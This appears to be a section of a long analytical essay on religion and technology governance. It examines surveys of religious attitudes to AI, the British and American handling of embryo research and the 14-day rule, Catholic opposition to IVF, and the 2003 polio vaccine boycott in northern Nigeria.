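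Opinion on AI within religion is less clear. Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024) reports an American Bible Society survey that found 68% of people doubted AI could help with their spiritual practices. Movieguide's *Why More Americans Are Worried About AI* quotes a 2025 Pew finding that 73% of Americans did not want AI to play a role in religion. But 48% of practising Christians told Barna they would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily. Barna's figure covers only practising Christians, and its question was more favourable to AI. Someone may trust an app that reminds them to pray and still object to AI having a role in religion.

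Campaigners who hope to teach congregations about AI will find churchgoers split on whether they want to be taught. In Lifeway's survey, 42% would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI and 43% would not. Half of those under 30 would value one, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over. Barna found that one in three practising Christians wanted their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12% of pastors felt ready to give it. Many pastors have little experience with AI. In a Lifeway telephone poll of 1,003 Protestant pastors, reported by Christianity Daily, 10% used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 18% of pastors were deliberately avoiding it and another 20% were ignoring it.

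### Holding other things constant

Neither Barna nor Lifeway can show whether religion itself makes a difference. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) is the best attempt to find out. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, asking how religious they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how worried they were about eight possible results of AI. These included fake photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, and cute robot kittens that teach kindergarten children to read and become their favourite friends.

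Palm and colleagues then ran a regression that controlled for sex, race, education, income, party, use of AI tools and several attitudes to science. Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more worry, with both measured from 1 to 7. The most religious people were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). For comparison, women were about a quarter of a point more worried than men.

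Religious Americans were a little more anxious about particular uses of AI, but religiosity had no detectable association with support for developing AI further (an estimate of −0.01 per point) or with the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks (0.01). These results give little support to the assumption that religious people are likely to oppose AI.

The result is less certain because Palm and colleagues set out to study age, but their published table of results doesn't include it. In 2024 Pew still found that people aged 65 and over were 20 points more likely than people under 30 to be mainly concerned about AI, so part of the half point could be an effect of age.

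The regression may also have held too much constant. It controlled for people's trust in science and their agreement that scientists should understand every problem before releasing more AI. If faith makes someone cautious about new technology in general, and therefore about AI, comparing that person only with equally cautious people hides some of the influence of faith. Religion's full association with attitudes to AI could therefore be stronger than these estimates.

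### AI researchers and the American public

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared religious people in two groups. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, and 825 American adults. They asked about AI with subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, for example by seeing a colour or feeling pain. The AI researchers were much less religious than the public.

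| How religious are you? (1 = not at all, 7 = very) | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 33.1% |
| 2 or 3 | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 or 6 | 12.9% | 26.6% |
| 7 | 3.0% | 10.9% |

The average is about 2.1 for the researchers and 3.4 for the public. This only partly supports the Future of Life Institute's complaint that the people behind AI have an unrepresentative outlook, because 78% of the researchers worked in universities and many were doctoral students, who have no say in what OpenAI releases. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, so the sample may not be typical even of academics.

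Among the public, more religious people were more likely to support immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, and to support banning it. Among the researchers, more religious people were more likely to agree that governments should encourage its development and deployment. Overall, 66% of the public wanted regulation now and 31% wanted a ban, while 29% of the researchers wanted governments to encourage development and deployment.

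Dreksler and colleagues held political views constant, along with age, sex and use of AI, and found that Americans further to the right were less keen on regulation. Because religious Americans lean to the right, a simple comparison of religious and non-religious people would have understated the link between religion and support for regulation among the public, and could easily have hidden it.

The evidence for this contrast between the two groups is thin. In their text, Dreksler and colleagues give the direction of these associations but not their size. They describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They related respondents' judgements of fourteen statements about governance and risk to five personal characteristics, which makes 70 possible associations in each group. Three or four of these would look statistically significant by chance alone.

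The result for researchers also depends on very few people. About 250 researchers answered each question on governance, and only about 40 of them would have rated their religiosity at 5 or above. Half of the researchers came from Asia and only 15% from North America, whereas 92% of the public sample came from North America. The analysis did not control for region of origin or education. Perhaps the more religious researchers came from countries where people are more optimistic about AI, in which case their religion may have had nothing to do with the result. Differences in education could also have affected it.

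Dreksler and colleagues also asked whose views should count in judging whether an AI system has subjective experience, which is closer to the question of who should decide. In both groups, more religious people gave more weight to policymakers and the public. This is a mild preference for wider participation, though the finding comes from the same exploratory analysis. The survey offered eight sources of judgement, including the AI system itself, but no clergy or theologians, so respondents could not say they wanted to hear from them.

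### Causes in both directions

None of these surveys shows whether religion shapes people's attitudes to AI or something else shapes both. Palm and colleagues describe two studies from 2023 that were designed to come closer to identifying causes. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright reported that people who were thinking about God were more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems.

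Unlike a survey, an experiment can support a claim about causes. If researchers choose at random who thinks about God first, the two groups will be alike on average in age, education and politics. One possible explanation for the finding is that a believer who is thinking about God has a lower opinion of human judgement, and so objects less when a machine replaces it.

This finding and the extra worry that Palm and colleagues found among religious Americans can both be true, because a brief reminder of God differs from a lifetime of belief, and taking a machine's advice on what to buy differs from being calm about robot carers. Psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of such brief reminders, so the finding deserves little weight unless independent teams can repeat it with large samples. Even a solid effect would be evidence about whether people accept AI, not about whether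 it is legitimate in the normative sense. If a company got people to trust its chatbot by showing them a psalm first, the chatbot's advice would be no better and the company would have no more right to give it.

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson and colleagues studied the reverse influence, that of science and automation on religion. Using survey data from 68 countries, they found that contact with science had little or no effect on how religious people were, but that contact with automation, including robots and AI, may make them less religious. They argued that automation gives people abilities that seem superhuman and seem to break the laws of nature, so people may feel less need for a god.

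If this is right, AI could shrink the religious communities whose consent its critics demand. But countries that automate also tend to become richer and more urban, and their people tend to spend longer in school. Any of these changes could weaken religion, which was declining in many countries well before chatbots existed. Barna's finding that practising Christians are heavy users of AI is also some evidence against the idea, although a single survey cannot show whether those users will still be practising in ten years.

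### Beyond the United States

Americans worry about AI more than most other people do. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest, at roughly half of adults, in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Most people in Brazil and Greece are Christian, while about four in ten Australians have no religion, so concern can be high in both religious and more secular countries. As in the United States, older people, women and people with less education were particularly likely to be concerned, and so were people who used the internet less.

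We can learn little from national averages about what Muslims or Hindus think of AI. India, for example, has about 200 million Muslims and tens of millions of Christians and Sikhs, so its average doesn't reflect the views of Hindus alone. If Indonesians or Turks worried less about AI than Italians, Islam would be one possible reason, but so would a younger population, a faster-growing economy, or less news coverage of its risks. Comparing Muslims and Christians within Nigeria would be more informative, because both groups are large and live under the same national government. Researchers could then check whether any difference also appears in other religiously mixed countries.

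A correlation between countries can be the opposite of the correlation among people within them. Religious people in each of two countries could be more worried about AI than their non-religious neighbours, while the more religious country is less worried overall.

| | Share of people who are religious | Worried, among the religious | Worried, among the non-religious | Worried, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
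| Country A | 80% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Country B | 30% | 60% | 50% | 53% |

Religious people are 10 points more worried about AI than non-religious people in both countries, and something other than religion makes everyone in country B more worried. Anyone who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that religion calms people's fears of AI, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Interviewing more people in each country would not help, because the comparison would still rest on two countries. Comparing 25 countries is not much better when they differ in dozens of ways.

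Differences in language and knowledge also make survey answers hard to compare across countries. "Concerned" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. In a country where few people have used a chatbot, respondents who choose "equally concerned and excited" may mean little more than "I don't know".

### Shinto, Buddhism and Japan's robots

People often make this kind of comparison when they claim that Japan's religions lead Japanese people to welcome robots. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits called *kami* may inhabit rocks, trees and other things that Westerners consider lifeless. Some Buddhists believe that humans are not the only ones with the potential for enlightenment. Proponents argue that people raised with such ideas are not disturbed by a robot with something like a mind, whereas people raised in Christian cultures reserve souls for humans and see such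 a machine as a threat.

Dreksler and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people in countries such as Japan and China are more likely to attribute mental states to machines than people in the United States, Germany and Italy. This does not show that Japanese people welcome such machines, because a person who thinks a robot has a mind may like it less for that reason. In Dreksler and colleagues' own survey, 59% of the American public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

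Shinto is not a Chinese tradition, so it cannot by itself explain a tendency that Chinese and Japanese people share. Buddhism is a better candidate because it has a long history in both countries, but most Chinese people identify with no religion and few Japanese adults say religion is very important to them.

Defenders of the claim can answer that old religious ideas, like the ancestor rites, survive among people who do not call themselves religious, and have become habits of thought that even atheists may share. They may be right, but this makes the claim harder to test. If everyone in Japan has absorbed the same habits, no survey within Japan can detect their effect, and a comparison with the United States cannot separate it from the effects of Japan's shortage of workers, large robotics industry or decades of comics with friendly robot heroes.

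The religious explanation would be easier to check if it allowed for differences among Japanese people. If Shinto practice makes people warmer towards robots, those who regularly visit shrines should be warmer towards them than neighbours of the same age and education who never go. A survey that found no such difference would count heavily against the explanation, even if robots were popular in Japan overall.

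## Embryo research in Britain and the United States

The dispute over research on human embryos can help show what happens when a government gives religious institutions a hearing, which polls of religious people's views cannot. Britain and the United States are a natural comparison because they faced this dispute at the same time. In July 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish. Scientists could now study human embryos outside the body. Many Christians believed that an embryo had the moral status of a child and that nobody should experiment on one. By 1990 Britain had a law on the research that is still in force. Congress has never passed a general law permitting or banning it, and has argued mostly about whether taxpayers should fund it.

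### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee of sixteen under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, Warnock (1984) praised ministers for choosing members from many professions and from "the many religious traditions within society". The committee included six doctors, a developmental biologist, several lawyers and social workers, and one theologian, Anthony Dyson of the University of Manchester. Other members were religious too, including John Marshall, a Catholic neurologist who had sat on the Vatican's commission on birth control in the 1960s.

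The committee took evidence from the Church of England's Board for Social Responsibility, a committee of Catholic bishops, the Salvation Army, Reform and Liberal rabbis, the South London Islamic Mission, an institute of Indian culture and the Science Fiction Foundation. The Chief Rabbi and a Jesuit priest gave evidence in person. Members of the public sent 695 letters and submissions. The committee still regretted hearing from fewer minority groups than it had wanted.

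It asked how people ought to treat an embryo rather than when a person begins to exist, because it thought any answer to the second question would mix facts with moral judgements. The majority concluded that an embryo has a special status and deserves some legal protection, but less than a child. The majority would let scientists use embryos in research under licence if they had no other way to get the results. The law would be a minimum, and communities could hold themselves to stricter rules.

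The committee still had to decide when research must stop. It admitted that development is continuous and that no single stopping point follows from biology, but it wanted a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety". Witnesses had suggested several possible limits.

| Days after fertilisation | Stage of development | Who favoured a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Implantation in the womb begins | Some groups |
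| 11 to 13 | Implantation is complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | Just before the primitive streak usually forms | British Medical Association |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23, less a safety margin | The neural tube begins to close | People who thought only the embryo's capacity for pain mattered |

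The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of individual development. Warnock also liked the number's simplicity, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

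The 14-day limit was a compromise among people who already accepted some research. It offered little to those who objected to research from the first day, and three members, Madeline Carriline, Jean Walker and Marshall, refused to endorse it. They argued that an embryo, in the right environment, will develop into something everyone calls a person, and that it is wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it. Their dissent doesn't cite scripture or assert that an embryo is a person. An atheist can weigh their argument, so it meets the standard of public reason. They also predicted that the limit would not last.

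Four more members, including Dyson, the committee's theologian, would allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. The committee therefore backed research by thirteen to three, but creating embryos for it by only nine to seven.

### From the report to the 1990 Act

Many MPs still opposed embryo research after the report appeared. On 15 February 1985, seven months later, MPs presented petitions for a ban, including one from Edgbaston with over 3,000 signatures, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates. The same day, the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned the research, but the bill failed because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time.

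Over the next five years, scientists, doctors and families affected by inherited disease formed a lobby for embryo research, and two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme to show that regulation could work. In April 1990, just before the decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease. Christians were on both sides. John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, who had trained as a physiologist, spoke in favour of research in the House of Lords, where Anglican bishops have seats.

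The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that they would get a separate vote on embryo research (Hansard, 1990), and the parties let them follow their consciences. MPs rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195 (Christian Institute, *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*).

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed embryo research only under licence, for a short list of purposes, and until day 14 or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. It created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license laboratories and fertility clinics. The HFEA's members have included a rabbi, Julia Neuberger, and an Anglican bishop, Richard Harries, so religious people have helped run the system as well as debate it.

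Parliament has since loosened the Act but kept the 14-day limit. Dickson (2001) reports that MPs voted by 366 to 174 in December 2000 to allow research into treatments for serious diseases. They updated the Act again in 2008, despite loud opposition from Catholic bishops. *Guest leader* (Warnock, 2008) congratulated them on their "admirable good sense".

### American policy

American officials had considered a 14-day limit before Warnock did. Under federal rules from 1975, the government could not fund IVF research until a national Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board began work in 1978 and held public hearings around the country. Its members included Richard McCormick, a Jesuit and one of the best-known Catholic moral theologians in America. In 1979 the board reported that research on embryos up to 14 days old could be ethically acceptable.

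The government did not act on the report. It let the board lapse in 1980, and no later administration revived it. Because the rule requiring the board's review stayed in place, nobody could get federal money until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993.

An expert panel at the National Institutes of Health then recommended funding some embryo research. President Clinton accepted only part of its advice, and Republicans won control of Congress in the November 1994 elections. In January 1996 Congress added the Dickey–Wicker amendment to a spending law. It bars the federal health department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys or endangers them. Congress has kept renewing it. The amendment does not restrict privately funded research, so an American company could legally do experiments that a university could not do with a federal grant, unless state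 law forbade them.

The dispute grew in 1998, when scientists in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo a few days old, but the cells could then multiply in the laboratory for years as a "line". Clinton's lawyers concluded that the government could fund work on the cells as long as somebody else had paid to destroy the embryo.

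In August 2001, weeks after Pope John Paul II had urged him in person to reject embryo research, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. He wanted to use cells from embryos that were already dead without giving anyone a reason to destroy more. He spoke of more than 60 lines, but only about twenty proved usable. In 2006 and 2007, Congress passed bills to widen the funding, and Bush vetoed both.

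President Obama removed Bush's cut-off date in March 2009, which let the government fund work on newer stem cell lines from embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment. He could not remove the Dickey–Wicker amendment, so federal money still could not pay for destroying the embryos. Opponents sued, and in 2010 a judge briefly stopped the funding.

The public was less divided than the politicians. In Pew's polls during Bush's presidency, most white evangelicals thought protecting embryos was more important than doing embryonic stem-cell research. Most white mainline Protestants put the research first, as did most white Catholics, despite their bishops' opposition. In 2013 Pew found that about one American in five considered the research morally wrong, while about half said the same of abortion.

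### Did including religious voices make the difference?

Britain and the United States both listened to religious views on embryo research, but Britain reached a lasting settlement while the United States quarrelled for thirty years. The American Ethics Advisory Board also had a theologian, held public hearings and arrived at the same 14-day limit. Religious opponents of embryo research later had far more influence on Bush than they ever had on a British government, so if inclusion means having a real effect on the decision, the United States included them more.

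In Britain, the Commons voted by more than three to one for a ban on embryo research seven months after the Warnock Committee's report, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the committee's consultation had won people over. Supporters of research gained a majority between 1985 and 1990, when the main new influences were the scientists' campaign and the prospect of preventing inherited disease.

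The contrast in stability is also less sharp than it looks. The Dickey–Wicker amendment was passed only six years after the British Act and has remained in force under presidents of both parties. The policy on stem-cell lines, which an executive order could reverse, did change with each president.

Political institutions explain much of this. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass its bills, and in 1990 the government set aside time for MPs to settle the question. In the United States, majorities in both houses voted for wider stem-cell funding in 2006, but they needed two thirds to override Bush's veto. Under British rules the bill would have become law. But a parliamentary system does not guarantee that research will be allowed. Germany also has one, and in 1990 it passed a law that effectively banned embryo research and has kept the ban for decades.

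Party politics also mattered. British parties treated embryo research as a matter of conscience, so MPs could lose the vote without embarrassing their party. By the 1990s opposition to abortion was part of the Republican platform, and white evangelicals were among the party's most loyal voters. A Republican who supported embryo research risked a challenge from a well-organised movement, and British churches had no comparable movement.

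Abortion is the hardest influence to separate from the others. The Warnock Committee had to leave it out because it lay outside the terms of reference. But The Christian Institute's *Abortion votes* shows that MPs debated the time limit for abortion as part of the same bill, the day after they voted on embryos. Both votes were free votes. In the United States, the Supreme Court, not legislators, had settled abortion in 1973. Opponents could not ban it, so they used other questions about embryos to try to establish that unborn life deserves protection.

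A comparison of two countries cannot show how much each of at least five possible causes contributed. Inclusion may have helped in Britain, perhaps by giving MPs a respectable middle position to adopt when they were ready. But it is not enough on its own, because the American board was also inclusive and achieved almost nothing.

British objectors were mostly outvoted. The number of MPs who voted against research fell only from 238 in 1985 to 195 in 1990, while the number in favour rose from 66 to 366. Some MPs changed their minds, but much of the shift probably came from MPs who had not voted in 1985 or had entered Parliament since. In 2000, when the narrower question was whether to extend research to more diseases, 32% of those voting were opposed, compared with 35% in 1990. Thompson, in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, acknowledges that some people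 still oppose all embryo research.

British opponents of embryo research still got something from the process. Their arguments appear in the committee's report in a form they could recognise, their representatives voted freely, and the law treats an embryo as more than laboratory material. A Catholic bioethics centre still relies on that principle in *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, where it calls on the regulator to respect the embryo's "special status". People who lose this way have less reason to object to how the decision was made, even if they think the decision itself was wicked. The thirteen-year American block on funding was worse in this respect for both sides. It gave opponents of research most of what they wanted, but no official had to defend it and no legislator had to vote for it.

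### The Catholic Church and IVF

IVF is the best evidence that a technology can become widely accepted without a major religion's approval. *Donum Vitae*, a 1987 Vatican instruction signed by Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, condemned IVF even for a married couple using their own egg and sperm. The Church objected that clinics discard embryos and that IVF separates conception from sex. Because of the second objection, it would oppose IVF even if no embryos were lost.

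Many Catholics have used IVF despite the Church's opposition. More than ten million people have been born through IVF, and largely Catholic Spain has some of the busiest clinics in Europe. In a 2013 Pew survey, about one in eight American Catholics called IVF morally wrong, roughly the same share as among Americans in general. In 2024, more than six in ten Catholics and white evangelicals told Pew that access to IVF was a good thing. That year Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state law on wrongful death, and several clinics suspended treatment. Alabama is one of America's most religious and conservative states, but its legislature passed a law to protect the clinics within three weeks.

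The Church has sometimes influenced the law more than people's behaviour. Italy restricted IVF tightly in 2004. When campaigners forced a referendum the next year, the bishops told Catholics to stay at home, and only about a quarter of voters turned out, which made the result invalid. Many Italian couples went to clinics abroad, and the courts later struck down much of the law.

Most people use IVF because they want a child, and their neighbours can see that child, whereas embryo research promises treatments for strangers at some later date. Support for IVF also doesn't always extend to the practices it involves. Gallup found in 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying leftover embryos, which is routine in many clinics. Such wide acceptance of IVF shows that the Vatican did not represent the views of ordinary Catholics on it, but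 it doesn't refute the Vatican's argument.

### From 14 days to 30

The 14-day rule has lasted a long time, but that is weaker evidence of a good compromise than it seems, because for most of that time the rule stopped nobody. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, points out that for decades scientists could not keep embryos alive outside the body for more than about seven days. Several groups have since kept them alive until day 12 or 13. British laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British policy centre.

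Pressure to change the rule grew once it began to restrict scientists' work. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day guideline in 2021. In 2024 the HFEA recommended that the government change the law to extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days, within which each project would have to justify its own limit to the HFEA. A 30-day limit would let researchers watch the neural tube close and the first organs form, which could help explain miscarriages and some disabilities.

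Nuffield took advice from experts and interested groups, as Warnock had, but it also held a citizens' summit of 110 people, broadly representative of the population, and sought out groups that medical research often overlooks. A panel like this can include religious people in proportion to their numbers, without relying on religious leaders to speak for them. But its views depend heavily on what the organisers tell it. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, objects that participants learned about the benefits of longer research from the scientists who stand to gain from it, and that earlier promises of cures now look exaggerated. Norah Fogarty of King's College London says that 110 is a normal size for such a panel and that the review brought the public back into the discussion.

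The case for a longer limit also rests on what researchers need. Warnock's committee tied its limit to a change in the embryo. Greely would set it by when researchers most need embryos, which is the first four or five weeks, before tissue from miscarriages and abortions becomes easier to obtain. Nuffield gives weight to both, but the neural tube matters in its argument mainly because scientists want to study it. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut objects that many experiments on living people would be informative too, and we forbid them even when the subjects consent (许, 2026, *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Supporters of the change answer that an embryo at 30 days is still far from being able to feel pain. Nuffield also considered 56 days, by which time most major organs have formed, but found less public support for it.

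The Christian Institute called the push for a longer limit "a moral outrage". The three dissenters had warned in 1984 that people were already asking for more than 14 days. Only Parliament can change the limit, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

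## Vaccination: the polio boycott in northern Nigeria and the use of religious messengers

British scientists could study embryos despite the bishops' continuing objections, but eradicating polio requires the cooperation of nearly every parent. The virus paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, mostly small children, and it survives wherever enough children are unvaccinated. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria boycotted the vaccination campaign, and religious leaders played a large part in both the boycott and its end. Researchers have since tested whether religious leaders can persuade people to accept vaccines and other health advice, with mixed results.

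### How the boycott began

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership of UN agencies, governments and the charity Rotary International, had cut the world's cases from over 350,000 in 1988 to under 500 in 2001. In northern Nigeria its teams went door to door giving children oral vaccine drops. In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician in the city of Kano who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for the vaccinations to stop. He claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained anti-fertility substances, and said "modern-day Hitlers" had also added viruses that cause AIDS. Local imams and Islamic teachers repeated his warning.

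Ahmed could not stop the campaign, but state governors could, because Nigerian states run primary health care. Kano's new governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, who had just won office with the council's support, suspended vaccination. His government argued that it was better to lose even ten children to polio than to let hundreds of thousands of girls, or possibly millions, become infertile. That would have been a reasonable choice if the vaccine sterilised girls, but nobody ever produced good evidence that it did. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) lists five states that suspended vaccination: Kano, Zamfara, Kaduna, Bauchi and Niger. All but Kano resumed within a few months.

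Many people in Kano had a specific reason to believe Ahmed. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) describes how the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children there during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Pfizer gave Trovan to 100 children and the standard treatment to another 100. Five children in the first group died and six in the second, so the deaths do not show that Trovan was the worse drug. The scandal was over whether Pfizer had obtained consent. Thirty families sued in New York, alleging that it had never obtained theirs, and a Nigerian government panel called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug". Pfizer denied putting any patient at risk. A court case over the drug trial began in April 2003, and Ahmed cited the drug trial when he called for the boycott three months later.

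The free vaccine looked suspicious. Only 4% of children in the north had received all their routine immunisations, and families struggled to get basic medicines at local clinics, yet strangers kept arriving with drops for polio alone. An American reporter quoted by Jegede compared this to someone going from house to house in the United States handing out $100 bills. Some Nigerians, in the south as well as the north, also connected vaccination with a government policy from the 1980s that limited women to four children.

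The Emir of Dutse, a traditional ruler, asked why Nigerian children should take an oral vaccine that was not good enough for American children. The question was fair, because the oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that very occasionally causes paralysis or mutates into a form that spreads. Countries that had eliminated polio could avoid this risk by switching to a more expensive injected vaccine. The oral vaccine was still the better choice for Nigeria because it is cheap, easy to give and good at stopping transmission, but parents needed to trust the person who explained this.

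Nigeria's recorded polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in *Wild poliovirus type 1 and type 3 importations* (2009) that the virus spread from Nigeria to 20 previously polio-free countries in Africa and Asia between 2002 and 2006. Ghinai and colleagues put the cost of responding to the outbreaks at more than $500 million. The boycott did not cause all of this. Nigeria's vaccine coverage was already poor, the count of countries begins a year before the boycott, and cases peaked two years after Kano resumed vaccination. But some fathers in Kano kept refusing the vaccine for years, so the boycott may also have contributed to the later toll.

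### Tests, a new supplier and the Sultan

The federal government first tried to settle the matter with laboratory tests. In October 2003 it appointed a technical committee, which sent samples abroad. Ahmed's council rejected the committee's report because, it said, Muslims were not properly represented. The government then formed a second committee with members from Jama'atu Nasril Islam, the Muslim body whose leaders the Future of Life Institute has since met in Abuja, but left out the Muslims who were objecting. The council rejected that committee too because it wanted to nominate its own members.

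In February 2004 the government agreed to have the vaccine tested in a Muslim country, and sent state and religious representatives to watch tests in Indonesia, India and South Africa. But Haruna Kaita, a professor of pharmacy who led the team in India, announced that he had found traces of oestrogen. The eradication initiative blamed slightly impure water used in the testing, and said the amount Kaita reported could not affect anyone's health anyway. Kaita later complained that the polio authorities had refused to engage with northern scientists and had treated a simple scientific issue as a religious or political one.

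Kano's own delegation came back satisfied with the vaccine made by Biopharma, an Indonesian company, and recommended the company as the new supplier. Kano's leaders had inspected and chosen this vaccine themselves, though nobody had shown that it was any safer. Ghinai and colleagues think the freedom to choose a supplier allowed Shekarau and the emirs to resume vaccination without losing political capital.

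Diplomacy also helped. The World Health Organization (WHO) normally dealt only with national governments, but its polio chief, David Heymann, went directly to Shekarau. The UN sent Ibrahim Gambari, the son of a northern emir, who could talk to people the president could not reach. In March 2004 the Sultan of Sokoto, the region's highest traditional and spiritual leader, declared the vaccine safe, and he later led vaccination drives. Kano resumed vaccination at the end of July, and Shekarau eventually had his daughter vaccinated in public.

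It took another twelve years to stop the virus in Nigeria. *From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* describes how health officials began rebuilding trust in 2008 with roadside film shows in a district of Kano, and won over Muslim clerics who had opposed the vaccine. In 2013 gunmen killed at least nine polio vaccinators in the city of Kano. Nigeria found its last case of wild polio in 2016, in Borno, where the militant group Boko Haram had kept vaccinators out. On 25 August 2020 an independent commission certified WHO's African region free of wild polio.

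Clerics and emirs deserve some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much, because Nigeria also improved its disease surveillance and campaign management. The oral vaccine's rare drawback remains, and in 2021 mutated vaccine virus paralysed hundreds of Nigerian children, mostly in areas where too few were vaccinated. Rumours persist too. *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* reports interviews with 22 leaders in one of the states that had joined the boycott. They generally supported childhood vaccination on religious grounds but still heard people say that vaccines were meant to limit births.

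### How religious was the boycott?

Ahmed drew much of his influence from leading a religious council, and the rumour was specifically about Muslim girls. Some northern Muslims also had religious doubts about vaccination in general, such as whether they should accept medicine from non-Muslims, or how a vaccine could help a child whose health Allah had already decided.

But Ahmed's main allegation was about what the vaccine contained, and an atheist who believed it would have refused the vaccine too. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known Sunni scholars of the time, said he was astonished by his colleagues in Kano and that the vaccine's lawfulness was "as clear as sunlight". More than 50 Muslim countries had used it. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which represents Muslim governments, backed the eradication campaign in October 2003, but Kano continued its boycott for another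 nine months. If doctrine had been the obstacle, these endorsements should have had more effect.

Politics explains the timing better. In April 2003 President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south, won re-election against Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim from the north, who challenged the result in court. Shekarau belonged to Buhari's party and had a political motive to oppose Obasanjo. Southerners also controlled the well-paid jobs in the vaccination programme. One WHO official told Ghinai and colleagues that the vaccinations "just became a pawn" in a strategy to get more money from the federal government. Jegede, however, thinks Kano's leaders believed they were protecting their people. Both accounts may be right about different people, since a governor can exploit a fear that parents sincerely hold.

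In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of a polio campaign, saying the vaccine contained oestrogen. The boycott failed, unlike the one in northern Nigeria. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference to northern Nigeria's history, including the Pfizer trial, the four-child policy and people's low use of modern health services. Another difference is that Shekarau could stop the vaccinators from working, whereas the bishops could only advise parents to refuse the vaccine.

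Religion did matter in Nigeria. In the north, being Muslim was a political identity as well as a faith, and it influenced whom people trusted. Kano's leaders asked for vaccine from a Muslim country because they had no reason to suspect a manufacturer there. Test results from the federal government, however reassuring, could not have given them the same confidence.

### Experiments with religious messengers

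The Sultan's support coincided with a new supplier, months of negotiation and pressure from abroad, so we cannot tell from the boycott how much his support achieved. Experiments can isolate the messenger's effect. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,765 American Christians, recruited online in May and June 2021, who were at least moderately religious and had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. All participants watched a video of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, answering questions about the vaccines. They also read a short essay on doctors' support for the vaccines. A randomly chosen group also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious, and their version of the video opened with Collins declaring his "trust in Jesus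 as the source of all truth".

People who learned about Collins's faith trusted him 8.4 points more on a 100-point scale. Their intention to get vaccinated was only 1.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.7). Both effects were larger among more religious people. The experiment is good evidence that a shared faith makes an expert more trustworthy to believers, but it gives much less reason to expect them to act differently. Chu and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not track whether anyone got vaccinated. Collins is also a scientist, so we can't tell from this result whether a pastor with no medical training would do as well.

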